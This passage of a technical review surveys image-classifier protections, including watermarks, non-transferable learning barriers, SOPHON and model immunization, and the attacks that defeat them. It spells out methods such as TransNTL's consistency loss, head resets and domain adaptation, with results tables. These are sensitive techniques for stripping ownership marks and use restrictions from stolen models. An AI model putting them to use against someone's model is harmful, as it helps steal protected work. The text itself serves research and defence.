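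Each table cell gives accuracy on patched images, then on plain ones. The test used the computer-generated pictures from VisDA, a collection of images of objects in twelve classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8%, 88.9% | 10.1%, 89.0% | 15.4%, 92.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 13.5%, 89.0% | 9.9%, 89.2% | 15.6%, 92.7% |
| Head reset with full retraining | 14.9%, 88.8% | 10.0%, 88.7% | 15.7%, 92.5% |
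| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 15.0%, 89.4% | 10.1%, 89.1% | 16.2%, 92.7% |
| Unlabelled data | 14.8%, 89.5% | 10.0%, 89.0% | 16.3%, 92.6% |
| Overwriting | 14.3%, 88.8% | 9.9%, 88.8% | 14.7%, 92.0% |
| Pruning 70% of the weights | 12.9%, 79.2% | 9.7%, 56.7% | 14.5%, 82.1% |

None of the attacks removed the mark. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on patched images stayed between 12.9% and 15.0%. Pruning lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.3 points on SVHN, and no fine-tuning followed to recover the loss, so pruning would not have counted as a successful attack even if it had removed the mark.

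The other attacks have the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10, none of them reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so the attacker could have trained harder, as in the early tests on trigger sets. Wang and colleagues give the learning rate they used to train the NTL model, but not the rates they used to attack it. Gan and colleagues later weakened an NTL watermark considerably just by fine-tuning at higher rates.

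The tests also left out the threat that led Wang and colleagues to add the distance term, an attacker with a few labelled target images. Their attackers trained on source data. Resetting the head and retraining it on plain images doesn't train it to classify patched ones, so its failure on them is unsurprising if the extractor still puts them in a separate region. An attacker who had patched images with correct labels might have done much better.

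NTL has one advantage over a trigger set. A large enough disturbance of the weights can destroy a trigger set's memorised answers. An NTL mark consists of wrong answers, so the attacker has to make the model classify patched images correctly, which damaging the model does not do. Pruning, the most destructive of the six attacks, slightly lowered accuracy on patched images. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the model's failure on patched images depends on features of the target domain that have little to do with the main task, so the model does not forget it as it would a memorised trigger set.

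### A tighter barrier from mixed styles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group, argued in *Model Barrier* that NTL draws its boundary too loosely. It pushes apart the average features of a limited number of samples and gives little weight to outliers. Its distance measure also ignores class labels, which they thought could make the model worse at recognising source images.

Their method, the compact un-transferable isolation domain (CUTI), creates a third set of examples between the source and the target. These examples keep the content of target images but take on the style of source images, where style means things like texture, brightness and background. In each block of the network, CUTI calculates the average μ and the spread σ of every channel of the source features, passes both through a small learned layer, and applies them to the features f of the other image:

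new f = f × (transformed σ) + (transformed μ)

Training alternates between two losses, switching after each pass through the data. Both train the model to classify source images correctly. The first also trains it to misclassify the mixed examples, and the second trains it to misclassify real target images. The model therefore learns to fail on objects it could otherwise recognise, even when their style is close to that of the source.

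On digits, CUTI lowered target accuracy by an average of 55.9 points and source accuracy by 0.1, while NTL lowered them by 46.5 and 1.3. The NTL figures came from the original NTL paper, where the ordinary models were often less accurate on the target domain. For example, the ordinary MNIST model scored 98.0% on USPS in the CUTI experiments and 86.4% in the NTL ones. CUTI's larger drops in target accuracy may therefore be partly due to its models' higher starting accuracy.

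Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated all of the six attacks except pruning, using the NTL paper's settings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on patched images was 10.7% before the attacks and between 9.4% and 16.7% after them. The CUTI loss acts on the predictions and has no term for the distance between features, although training still changes the extractor. CUTI survived a head reset with full retraining, just as NTL had, so NTL's survival of that attack is weak evidence that its distance term was effective.

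The accuracy figures for plain images are hard to believe. EWC raised accuracy to exactly 100% on all seven datasets, including CIFAR-10, where the protected model had scored 86.8%. Fine-tuning on 30% of the training data would not normally produce a perfect score on unseen photographs, so the tests may have included images the attacker had trained on. Either way, we cannot tell from these figures how useful the attacked models were.

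### The barrier also blocks slightly noisy source images

In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024), Hong, Shen and Liu examined how protected models classify images from neither the source nor the target domain. They trained models with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, then added random noise to MNIST digits. At a moderate noise level, an ordinary model still classified 95.6% of the digits correctly. The NTL model classified 66.1% correctly and the CUTI model 9.1%, which is about the same as guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, even light noise reduced both protected models' accuracy to about 10%, while the ordinary model still classified nearly all the images correctly.

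The protected models failed on noisy source images in the same way as on the target domain. They assigned nearly all target images to a single class, and tended to assign lightly noisy source images to that class too. Target accuracy is therefore often close to 10% and not zero, because one image in ten belongs to the chosen class when ten classes are equally common. The models also became more confident as the noise increased, whereas an ordinary model becomes less confident when its input looks unfamiliar.

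Hong, Shen and Liu explain this by comparing how the errors on the two domains respond to small changes in the weights. The protected model's error on source images is low, but a small change raises it sharply. The same change has little effect on the error on target images, so the model keeps failing on them. Earlier research had linked this kind of stability, known as flatness, to behaviour that carries over well to new data. On this account, the trained failure carries over better than the trained skill, so the model also fails on any image that differs slightly from the source images.

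The plots fit this account but do not prove it, because the protected models also produce much larger class scores than an ordinary model, and large scores alone make the error change faster as the weights move. The models fail on noisy images whether or not this account is correct.

It also shows how the protection could harm legitimate users. The original experiments measured utility on clean source images, where NTL and CUTI lost little accuracy, but a customer with authorised images from a slightly worse camera might find the model useless. If models trained with a patch behave in the same way, someone else could invent a different patch, show that the model fails on it, and claim to be the owner. Wang and colleagues had left for later work the question of how to make the patch unique and hard to forge.

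### TransNTL uses clean answers to correct noisy ones

An attacker has no target images but can easily make noisy source images. The model fails on both in the same way, so correcting the failure on noisy source images might also correct it on the target. Hong, Shen and Liu built an attack called TransNTL on this idea.

The attack uses two errors. The first is the ordinary classification error on the attacker's labelled source images, L_ft. The second compares the model's answers to altered and clean versions of the same image:

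L_sd = max over p of the average KL divergence between f(p(x)) and f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a clean image x, and p is an alteration that adds random noise, multiplies the pixels by random factors close to 1, or blurs the image. The maximum selects whichever alteration currently changes the model's answers most. Training thus uses the model's good answers on clean images as targets for the altered ones. The attacker minimises L_ft + 0.2 × L_sd.

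To widen the narrow valley around the source task, each training step also includes a temporary move:

1. Take a batch of source images and make the three altered copies of each.
2. Compute the combined error and its gradient.
3. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that increases this error most, allowing larger weights to move further.
4. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
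5. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Gan and colleagues temporarily moved a model's weights in a similar way to defend a watermark, repairing it in nearby models where it was weak. Here the attacker uses the temporary move to find weights that can change slightly while the model still classifies source images well.

Hong, Shen and Liu used an ordinary learning rate. They ran Adam for up to 200 passes at 0.0001, the same rate Wang and colleagues used to train their NTL models. The 2019 attacks on trigger sets had worked mainly because larger steps made the model forget, whereas TransNTL changes what the attacker trains the model to do.

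This may also explain why the 2021 attack with unlabelled data failed. In that attack, the stolen model labelled images from similar domains. If it assigned most unfamiliar images to its single default class, the attacker was training it on its own mistakes and reinforcing the barrier. TransNTL takes its labels from clean source images, which the model classifies well.

### How much accuracy TransNTL recovers

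The attacker in the main experiments had 10% of the source data, or about 800 images. The table gives accuracy on the target domain, except in the last column. The ordinary model in the second column has no protection, so its accuracy is roughly what an attacker could hope to recover. For VisDA, the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs.

| Source and target | Ordinary model | Protection | Before attack | Full fine-tuning | Head reset with full retraining | TransNTL | Source accuracy lost to TransNTL |
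|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 68.5% | NTL | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 68.5% | CUTI | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 62.3% | 4.1 points |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | NTL | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 60.3% | 0.5 points |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | CUTI | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 65.2% | 3.0 points |
| VisDA | 34.0% | NTL | 5.5% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 4.6 points |
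| VisDA | 34.0% | CUTI | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.7% | 31.2% | 2.3 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning again had almost no effect, with or without a head reset. TransNTL recovered most of the missing accuracy in all six cases, while source accuracy fell by less than five points. The gains were smaller on VisDA because the task is harder, and even the ordinary model recognised only a third of the photographs. In every case, TransNTL recovered more target accuracy from CUTI, the newer and supposedly tighter barrier, than from NTL.

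Hong, Shen and Liu also tried four methods for removing backdoors, including fine-pruning. When the target was a separate dataset and the attacker had 10% of the source data, none raised an NTL model's target accuracy by more than 12 points, and the one that gained 12 points lost nearly 13 on the source. CUTI resisted them less consistently. With STL-10 as the source, one of the four methods raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.4% and lost only 3.8 points on the source. NTL also did much worse in the ownership test on VisDA, where three of the four methods raised its accuracy on patched images by 38 to 43 points and lost at most 3.2 points on plain ones. Existing attacks that earlier tests had left out could therefore exploit some of the weakness in both protections.

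Most of TransNTL's gain came from teaching the model to give consistent answers. For the NTL model trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on STL-10 was 10.1% after fine-tuning on clean images alone, 44.8% with the consistency error added, and 49.7% with the temporary move as well. The temporary move, which came from the theory of narrow valleys, also helped in the other cases, by about 3 to 6 points, but the attack works fairly well without it.

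The largest gain was in the ownership test on VisDA, where CUTI's accuracy on patched images rose from 17.6% to 89.3%. Its accuracy on plain images after the attack was 90.3%, so the owner could no longer use the difference between the two as evidence. However, an existing backdoor-removal method that fine-tunes with a similar temporary move had already raised patched accuracy to 83.2%, though it lowered plain accuracy more, so the cases where every other attack failed are better evidence for TransNTL.

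TransNTL did not completely remove the NTL mark on CIFAR-10. After the attack, accuracy was 77.3% on plain images and 38.3% on patched ones, a gap of 39 points. An unprotected model in the same experiment had a gap of 25 points, because the patch made the images harder to recognise. An owner who had measured the gap in enough unprotected models might still be able to argue that 39 points was unusual. For CUTI, the remaining gap was 28.6 points, which would be much harder to distinguish from that of an unprotected model.

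TransNTL was also effective against models trained to work only on images with an authorised patch. On VisDA, it raised accuracy on unauthorised data from 17.1% to 45.8% for models protected with NTL and from 20.0% to 47.8% for those protected with CUTI. An unprotected model reached 55.1%.

With fewer images, the attack reduces accuracy on the source data more. Using 1% of the source data, or about 80 images, it still raised CUTI's accuracy on STL-10 to 57.2%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.3 points. On VisDA, the attack on NTL lowered source accuracy by 18 points, and target accuracy reached only 12.9%. Neither result would count as removal under the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues used for watermarks. The attacker therefore needs some source data, but far less than the 30% with which the earlier attacks had failed.

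The main tests all used one family of networks, VGG. Hong, Shen and Liu could not get NTL to work on two newer designs because the model either lost too much accuracy on the source or kept too much on the target. CUTI worked on both, but TransNTL broke it. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, TransNTL raised accuracy on STL-10 from 10.1% to 60.3%, the same as for an unprotected model. Hong and colleagues later found that TransNTL also broke three newer protections, including SOPHON, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning.

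### Repairing the weakness in advance

Hong, Shen and Liu proposed that the owner use the attack's own consistency error while training the protected model:

new training loss = original NTL or CUTI loss + λ × L_sd

The owner computes L_sd on all the source data and weights it by λ. The model then learns to give noisy source images the same answers as clean ones, while still failing on the target. Noisy source images no longer reproduce that failure, so an attacker cannot use them to correct it.

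They tested this on CUTI, which had been the more vulnerable of the two methods. The table gives accuracy on the source, then on the target.

| Source and target | Protection | Before TransNTL | After TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | CUTI | 84.3%, 9.9% | 80.2%, 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | CUTI with the repair | 83.6%, 10.0% | 83.5%, 10.0% |
| VisDA | CUTI | 93.3%, 10.3% | 91.0%, 31.2% |
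| VisDA | CUTI with the repair | 95.4%, 7.0% | 92.7%, 23.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair stopped the attack completely and lowered the model's accuracy for its owner by less than a point. It should also make the model more useful to customers with slightly noisy images. The repair helped much less on VisDA. The attack still raised target accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 20.9 without the repair, to more than two-thirds of an unprotected model's accuracy.

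Even the CIFAR-10 result covers only an attacker who uses the same kinds of alteration that the defence trains on. An attacker who knew about the defence could try other changes to the source images, such as shifts in colour or contrast, and look for ones that still trigger the single default class. Hong, Shen and Liu did not test the defence against such an attacker.

An attacker can also get past the barrier without changing the weights. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to make unauthorised images look authorised, using 1% of the authorised data along with unlabelled unauthorised images. This raised accuracy on unauthorised images by up to 55.7 points.

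## 2025 to 2026: why replacing the classifier head breaks some protections and not others

Resetting the head and retraining it on source data had almost no effect on NTL or CUTI. In 2026 other researchers trained new heads on models that had supposedly forgotten a class, and the models could recognize the class again. The outcome depends on which part of the network holds the protection and which examples the new head learns from. Much of the evidence comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget a class or a set of examples without retraining it from scratch.

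The head computes a score for each class c from the features z:

score_c = w_c · z + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_c is a constant called the bias. The network then converts the scores into probabilities p_c. For each training image, the gradient for the weight that links feature i to class c is

gradient = (p_c − y_c) × zᵢ

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Someone who retrains only the head can choose any w and b, but cannot change z.

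### When the protection is in the head

A protection that changes only the classifier head is the easiest for an attacker to remove. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) lowered the bias of one class step by step until accuracy on that class reached zero. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) removed a class by setting its weights to zero and its bias to −10⁹. A bias of zero is not enough, because the class would still have the highest score whenever all the other scores were negative. Neither method changes the feature extractor, so a new head trained on labelled examples of the class will recognise it as well as a new head trained before the change.

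Many unlearning methods train the whole network and still end up close to this. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several of them to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. One method, which gives the images of the unwanted class random labels and continues training, lowered accuracy on that class from 94.0% to 0%. But when they froze the extractor and trained a new head on all ten classes, accuracy on the unwanted class was 92.5%.

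In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the head's weights for the class point towards that average. After unlearning, the forgotten class's features still clustered, but the head's weights for that class no longer pointed towards their average. Applying the same method to the head alone also gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, and slightly better accuracy on the others.

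However, the 92.5% figure overstates how much the model had retained. Gao and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the other nine classes, and a new head on its features recognised the tenth class 77.4% of the time. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) found the same on CIFAR-100, where new heads reached 75.5% accuracy on classes the network had never seen. New heads reached only 4.6% on a network with random weights. Features that distinguish many kinds of object also help to distinguish new ones. An attacker with labelled examples can therefore defeat a protection that works by removing knowledge, even if the removal was complete.

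Some methods do change the features. After one that raises the error on the unwanted class, a new head recovered 67.1% accuracy on that class, less than with the network that had never seen it. Gao and colleagues fixed the head's weights for each class to the average features of that class, so that training could not simply turn the weights away from those features. With one unlearning method, this reduced recovery to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other nine classes was 91.6%.

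### When the trigger has a feature of its own

Take a classifier with two classes, car and bird, and two features. The first is 1 for cars and −1 for birds. The second is 0 for every ordinary photograph and 3 for any picture with the owner's secret pattern. With only two classes, a single score is enough:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

The model outputs "car" if s is positive and "bird" if s is negative. Both weights in the owner's head equal 2, so the model outputs "car" for a bird with the secret pattern, and this misclassification is the watermark.

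The attacker resets the head to small random weights, say 0.1 and 0.05, and trains it on clean photographs. The probability of "car" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.525 for a car and 0.475 for a bird. The gradients are:

| Training image | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (0.525 − 1) × 1 = −0.475 | (0.525 − 1) × 0 = 0 |
| Bird | (0.475 − 0) × (−1) = −0.475 | (0.475 − 0) × 0 = 0 |

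Both images push w₁ up, and neither moves w₂. More clean data or more passes would make no difference, because the second feature is zero every time. Suppose training stops when w₁ reaches 2:

| Image | Features | Score with owner's head | Score with new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 2, car | 2, car |
| Bird | (−1, 0) | −2, bird | −2, bird |
| Bird with secret pattern | (−1, 3) | 4, car | −1.85, bird |

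The watermark no longer shows in the model's answers, but the extractor still outputs 3 for the secret pattern. If the owner puts the old head back, as Adi and colleagues did in their tests, the score returns to 4 and the watermark reappears.

The result would be different if the extractor gave marked pictures the features (1, 0), the same as a real car, as probably happened with the trigger set of Adi and colleagues. Any head that recognises cars would then classify them as cars too. Real networks probably fall between these extremes, since few features are exactly zero on all ordinary photographs. Retraining every layer could also weaken the second feature, because the weights that produce it may also be used for ordinary photographs.

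### When the target features have collapsed together

The same two features can represent a use restriction. Let the second be 0 for source images and 5 for target images, and consider two models:

| Model | Target cars | Target birds | Scores with owner's head | Best possible accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features moved | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 12 and 8 | 100% |
| Features collapsed | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 10 and 10 | 50% |

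Before any attack, both models classify every target image as a car and are right half the time. In the first model, cars and birds still differ in the first feature, and a new head trained on labelled target images can use that difference. In the second model, cars and birds have identical features, so any head must give both the same output.

This holds for any number of classes. If every target image has the same features z*, the head gives every image the same scores and therefore the same top class. With C equally common classes, that class is correct for exactly one image in C, which means 10% accuracy on STL-10. A larger head with several layers would not help, because it would also receive the same input every time.

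An owner cannot use the model's answers to tell these cases apart. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) proved in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned model can match a retrained one on every output for the training data and still have different features.

It is not obvious which case applies to NTL. According to *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), a version of NTL with an added class term assigns all target images to one class and pushes their features away from those of source images. The first model in the table also does both, and a new head breaks its protection completely. In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) objected that NTL can put a large distance between the two domains while the target classes remain distinct from each other, and that an attacker could get past the barrier with a few passes of head-only training.

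Features can also overlap without collapsing to a point. Cai and colleagues disguise a forgotten class by moving the features of its images onto those of the remaining classes. Let π be the share of images sent to a given class, Q the distribution of their disguised features, and P the distribution of that class's real features. If all classes are equally common, the classifier with the fewest errors overall recognises at most this fraction of the disguised images:

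KL(Q‖P) / (π − 1 − log π)

With one class forgotten out of ten and its images spread evenly over the other nine, π is 1/9 and the denominator is 1.31. A divergence of 0.1 then limits recognition of the forgotten class to 7.6%, and a divergence of zero reduces it to zero. An attacker willing to misclassify real members of the other classes could recognize more of the forgotten class. The method also assumes that the owner keeps the extractor on a server and edits the features before releasing them. An attacker who had the weights could skip the edit, so the owner would have to build the overlap into the extractor itself.

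### When the attacker has no target data

Suppose instead that the target classes differ only in the second feature, with cars at (0, 1) and birds at (0, −1), and that this feature is zero for all source images. Training a new head on source images never changes w₂, so the head's answers on target images depend on w₂'s random starting value. A few labelled target images would be enough to correct that value.

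Gao and colleagues showed this in a real network by training only the head of a CIFAR-10 model on nine of its ten classes. Accuracy on the missing class fell from 94.0% to 0%, even though the extractor had not changed and a head trained on all ten classes could still reach 94.0%. In the gradient formula, y_c is always 0 for a class with no examples, so training can only lower that class's score on the training images.

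Retraining a reset head on source data alone can sometimes remove the protection. In the "features moved" model above, a head with weights of 2 and 0.05 classifies both target classes correctly, giving cars a score of 2.25 and birds −1.75. The barrier was entirely in the owner's large second weight, which the reset removed. NTL survives head resets with source data, which therefore suggests that its barrier is at least partly in the features, but does not show whether the target classes have merged.

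### New heads trained on labelled target data

Hong and colleagues supplied the missing test in NTLBench, which runs the same experiments on five use restrictions. These are NTL; CUTI; CUPI, a later relative of CUTI; H-NTL, which trains the model to classify target images by their style instead of their content; and SOPHON, which simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the protected model.

The attacks used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with 10% of the training set and up to 50 passes. An unprotected model scored 88.2% on the source and 65.7% on the target. Each cell below gives target accuracy, then source accuracy, for an attacker with labelled target images.

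| Protection | Before attack | New head only | Existing head only | Head reset, then every layer | Every layer, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9%, 83.9% | 9.6%, 33.9% | 10.2%, 64.2% | 37.8%, 23.9% | 17.6%, 13.9% |
| CUTI | 10.7%, 85.1% | 9.7%, 30.2% | 10.6%, 38.0% | 15.9%, 13.3% | 8.8%, 10.1% |
| H-NTL | 9.9%, 87.2% | 9.7%, 19.1% | 10.0%, 87.1% | 10.4%, 19.0% | 53.3%, 84.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8%, 69.5% | 16.8%, 21.6% | 24.5%, 70.5% | 68.5%, 59.0% | 72.9%, 68.0% |
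| CUPI | 11.3%, 86.0% | 12.1%, 21.8% | 11.0%, 78.6% | 53.1%, 41.2% | 58.4%, 51.9% |

Training a new head on the frozen features left target accuracy between 9.6% and 16.8%. For four of the five protections, this is about the accuracy that collapsed features would produce. At least on this pair of datasets, the low accuracy also contradicts Ding and colleagues' prediction that a few passes would defeat NTL.

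Training every layer gave very different results, with SOPHON reaching 72.9% and CUPI 58.4%. Both therefore failed against an attacker who only wants the target domain. SOPHON even scored higher than the unprotected model, though that model had never trained on target images. Hong and colleagues do not report how well a model trained from scratch on the same target images performs, so it is unclear how much the stolen weights contributed.

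The attacks on CUTI left a model that was almost useless on both domains. Its target accuracy never exceeded 15.9%, and its source accuracy fell to 13.3% and 10.1%. CUTI looks like the most resistant method in the table, but a gentler attack might have worked better.

Resetting the head weakened the fine-tuning attack on H-NTL but strengthened it on NTL. Full fine-tuning without a reset raised H-NTL's target accuracy to 53.3% and kept source accuracy at 84.7%, while with a reset, target accuracy was only 10.4%. NTL's target accuracy was 37.8% with a reset and 17.6% without one. An owner who tested only one version of the attack could have misjudged either method.

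### Source data and unlabelled target data

Hong and colleagues repeated the attacks with 10% of the source data and no target images. They also tried six methods of domain adaptation, which adjust a model to new, unlabeled data. The first three columns below give only target accuracy, and the last two give target accuracy followed by source accuracy. The final column shows whichever adaptation method raised target accuracy most.

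| Protection | New head, source data | Head reset, then every layer, source data | Every layer, no reset, source data | TransNTL, source data | Best method with unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 44.3%, 81.7% | 52.8%, 71.5% (PLUE) |
| CUTI | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 61.0%, 81.3% | 63.8%, 76.1% (PLUE) |
| H-NTL | 10.2% | 16.2% | 10.1% | 63.7%, 86.3% | 42.1%, 85.0% (DIFO) |
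| SOPHON | 23.3% | 38.1% | 32.2% | 60.1%, 83.8% | 56.7%, 64.8% (SHOT) |
| CUPI | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 60.6%, 83.1% | 43.6%, 82.4% (PLUE) |

Ordinary fine-tuning on source data again did little to weaken NTL, CUTI or CUPI, with or without a head reset. SOPHON was less stable. Retraining every layer after a head reset raised its accuracy from 24.8% to 38.1% on the target data and from 69.5% to 82.2% on the source data, so the attacker's model was more accurate than the owner's on both.

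TransNTL, which needs no target images, raised target accuracy to between 44.3% and 63.7%. It lowered source accuracy by at most 3.8 points, within the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues used for watermarks.

Unlabelled target images were also enough to weaken all five protections. PLUE, which has the model label the new images and gives more weight to labels that seem reliable, raised target accuracy by 10.2 to 53.1 points across the five and was the best method against three. SHOT, which freezes the existing head and adapts the extractor to it, brought H-NTL's target accuracy to 41.9%. DIFO, which also uses a separate vision model trained on images and text, did almost the same. CoWA, another of the six methods, never gained more than 2.5 points. AdaContrast and DIFO left NTL and CUTI at 10% accuracy or less on both domains.

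An attacker with no labels would have trouble telling which of the six had worked, but this is a small obstacle because labelling a hundred images by hand would remove it.

### Lost information or difficult training?

When a new head fails, the features may no longer contain the information needed to separate the classes, or they may contain it in a form that is hard to learn from. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not directly show which is the case, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation of their results.

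On SOPHON's frozen features, the new head reached 16.8% on the target, but the owner's original head scored 24.8%. A better head therefore existed, but training did not find it, perhaps because the attacker had too few images. For the other four protections, both the old and new heads scored close to 10%, so a loss of information in the last layer remains a reasonable explanation for the low scores.

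The last layers' failure to separate the classes cannot explain what happened when the attacker trained every layer, because the images still contain the classes and earlier layers may still separate them. The clearest example is CUTI, where fine-tuning on labelled target images reached at most 15.9%, whereas PLUE reached 63.8% without any labels and TransNTL reached 61.0% without any target images. An attacker with labels has strictly more data to work with than PLUE does, so fine-tuning must have failed on CUTI because of how it used the data. The 15.9% therefore does not show what a better attack could achieve.

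The H-NTL result also looks like a training problem, because both attacks started from the same extractor and used the same kind of data. The gradient that the head sends back to the features of an image with label y is

Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_c

If the head gives all classes equal probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an image's features equals the average of the class weights minus w_y, the weight vector for the image's label. Training therefore moves the features towards w_y. In the owner's head, the class weights point to where the source classes already lie, so training can move target images into those existing clusters. After a reset, the weights are small and random, so they give the feature extractor little useful direction.

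*BIRD* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, even in ordinary transfer learning, full fine-tuning with a random head can distort a network's features, and that training the head first reduces the damage. Training the head first might not help here, since a new head trained on H-NTL's frozen target features learned almost nothing.

NTL's better result after a reset needs a different explanation. Protected models of this type can produce very large class scores, and if the head's weights are large, the gradient in the formula above is large too. The first steps of fine-tuning could then badly damage the extractor, which would fit the fall in NTL's source accuracy to 13.9%. A reset would remove those weights. But CUPI is similarly trained to maximise target error, and it did slightly better without a reset, so large weights are at best part of the explanation. Trying several learning rates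 with and without a reset would test this.

Some protections are explicitly designed to make training difficult. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, aim to slow down head-only retraining on a harmful task. They look at the curvature of the error in different directions, and define κ as the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size, the squared distance to the best head after t steps is at most

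(1 − 1/κ)^t × the starting value

When κ is 10, this guarantees that less than 0.003% remains after 100 steps. When κ is 10,000, it guarantees only that at most 99% remains. An attacker who stopped after 100 steps could easily conclude that the features were useless.

In the simplest version of their theory, however, the extractor preserves all the information in the input because it only multiplies the input by an invertible matrix θ. Any head w that works on the raw input therefore has an exact equivalent, θ⁻¹w, that works on the protected features. For squared error, an attacker could calculate the best head directly, without gradient descent.

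*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this protection on a ResNet-18. The researchers measured how far, in percent, a new head on the protected model fell short of one on the unprotected model, averaged over several points during training. When they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, the shortfall dropped from 5.61% to 0.93% on a flower dataset and from 35.58% to 10.09% on a vehicle dataset. The features had not changed, so most of the apparent protection came from the choice of training algorithm.

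### SpanKey and the choice of where to cut

An attacker can also discard more than the last layer. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, tested this on a use restriction that requires a secret key. The owner keeps a secret table, B, and makes each key k by adding up random multiples of its rows. At chosen layers, the program multiplies the values h by a factor that depends on the key:

new h = h × (1 + γ × tanh(k))

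The tanh function keeps the effect of each key value between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength of that effect. The head has one extra class, "reject", and the owner trains the model to choose it whenever the key is wrong. On MNIST digits, a small network scored 99.0% with a correct key and rejected 99.2% of the images when it had no key.

Yan assumed the attacker has the weights but not B. In one attack, the attacker deleted the reject class, kept the head's weights for the ten digits, and fine-tuned without a key. In another, the attacker kept only the first convolutional layer and trained a new head on its 3,136 outputs. The table compares both attacks with a network trained from scratch on the same images.

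| Labelled images | Fine-tuning, extractor frozen | Fine-tuning, every layer | New linear head on early features | New two-layer head on early features | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Fine-tuning on fifty images, about five per digit, was enough to remove the restriction. Freezing the extractor made no difference, so the protection was mostly in the head. However, the attacker's head started from the owner's weights for the ten digits, which could already recognise digits, so this is not a pure test of head replacement. Deleting the reject class may have removed much of the restriction before training began.

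The new heads on early features did no better than networks trained from scratch at any sample size. Yan concludes that training with keys had contaminated those features. But an unprotected network cut at the same layer might have done just as badly, since one convolutional layer extracts only simple patterns, and the experiment did not test one. The fine-tuning results also suggest that contamination is not the full explanation. With the extractor frozen, the later layers received input from that same first layer, without a key, and the model still reached 97.9%. The early features must therefore have contained enough information to recognise nearly all the digits, but a new head could not learn to use it from 50 images.

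## 2024 to 2026: models trained to resist later fine-tuning

The owners who used NTL and CUTI trained a model to fail on the target domain, then checked whether it still failed after a set of standard attacks. From 2024, several groups set a harder goal. They assume an attacker who has labelled target data and can train every layer, and they try to make that training require too many resources to be worthwhile. The natural comparison is again with a new model trained from scratch.

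### How SOPHON simulates the attacker

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, made simulated attacks part of the owner's training. They start with a finished model and repeat these steps 800 times:

1. Copy the current weights and choose an attack at random, with a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01 and the head either kept or reset.
2. Train every layer of the copy on the forbidden task for 50 steps, using Adam. After each step, measure its error on other examples of that task.
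3. Combine the 50 measurements, then change the original weights in the direction that makes the simulated attacker do worse.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the source domain to keep the model useful.

Computing an exact gradient for the third step would take a lot of computation, because it would have to account for how the starting weights influence all 50 training steps. Deng and colleagues instead use a standard approximation, in which they compute the gradient at the copy's weights and apply it to the original weights.

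The usual classification error is a poor choice for the third step. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient for that class's score has size 1 − p, which rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Pushing the error up therefore produces larger and larger gradients, and training often broke down. Deng and colleagues instead minimise

−log(1 − p)

Here the gradient has size p, so it shrinks as the model gets worse, and training settles. They also tried training the model to give all classes equal probability, which needs no labels but suppresses every classification task on those images. The first loss can be more selective. For example, an owner could use it to stop a model from guessing people's race from photographs while leaving other uses of face images intact.

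### SOPHON delays the attacker

The main test used a CAFormer, a recent type of image classifier, trained on ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. The forbidden task was CIFAR-10. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after the attacker made 20 passes through the data. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%.

| Model | Source accuracy before attack | Full fine-tuning | Head-only retraining | Head reset with full retraining |
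|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| NTL | 90.2% | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

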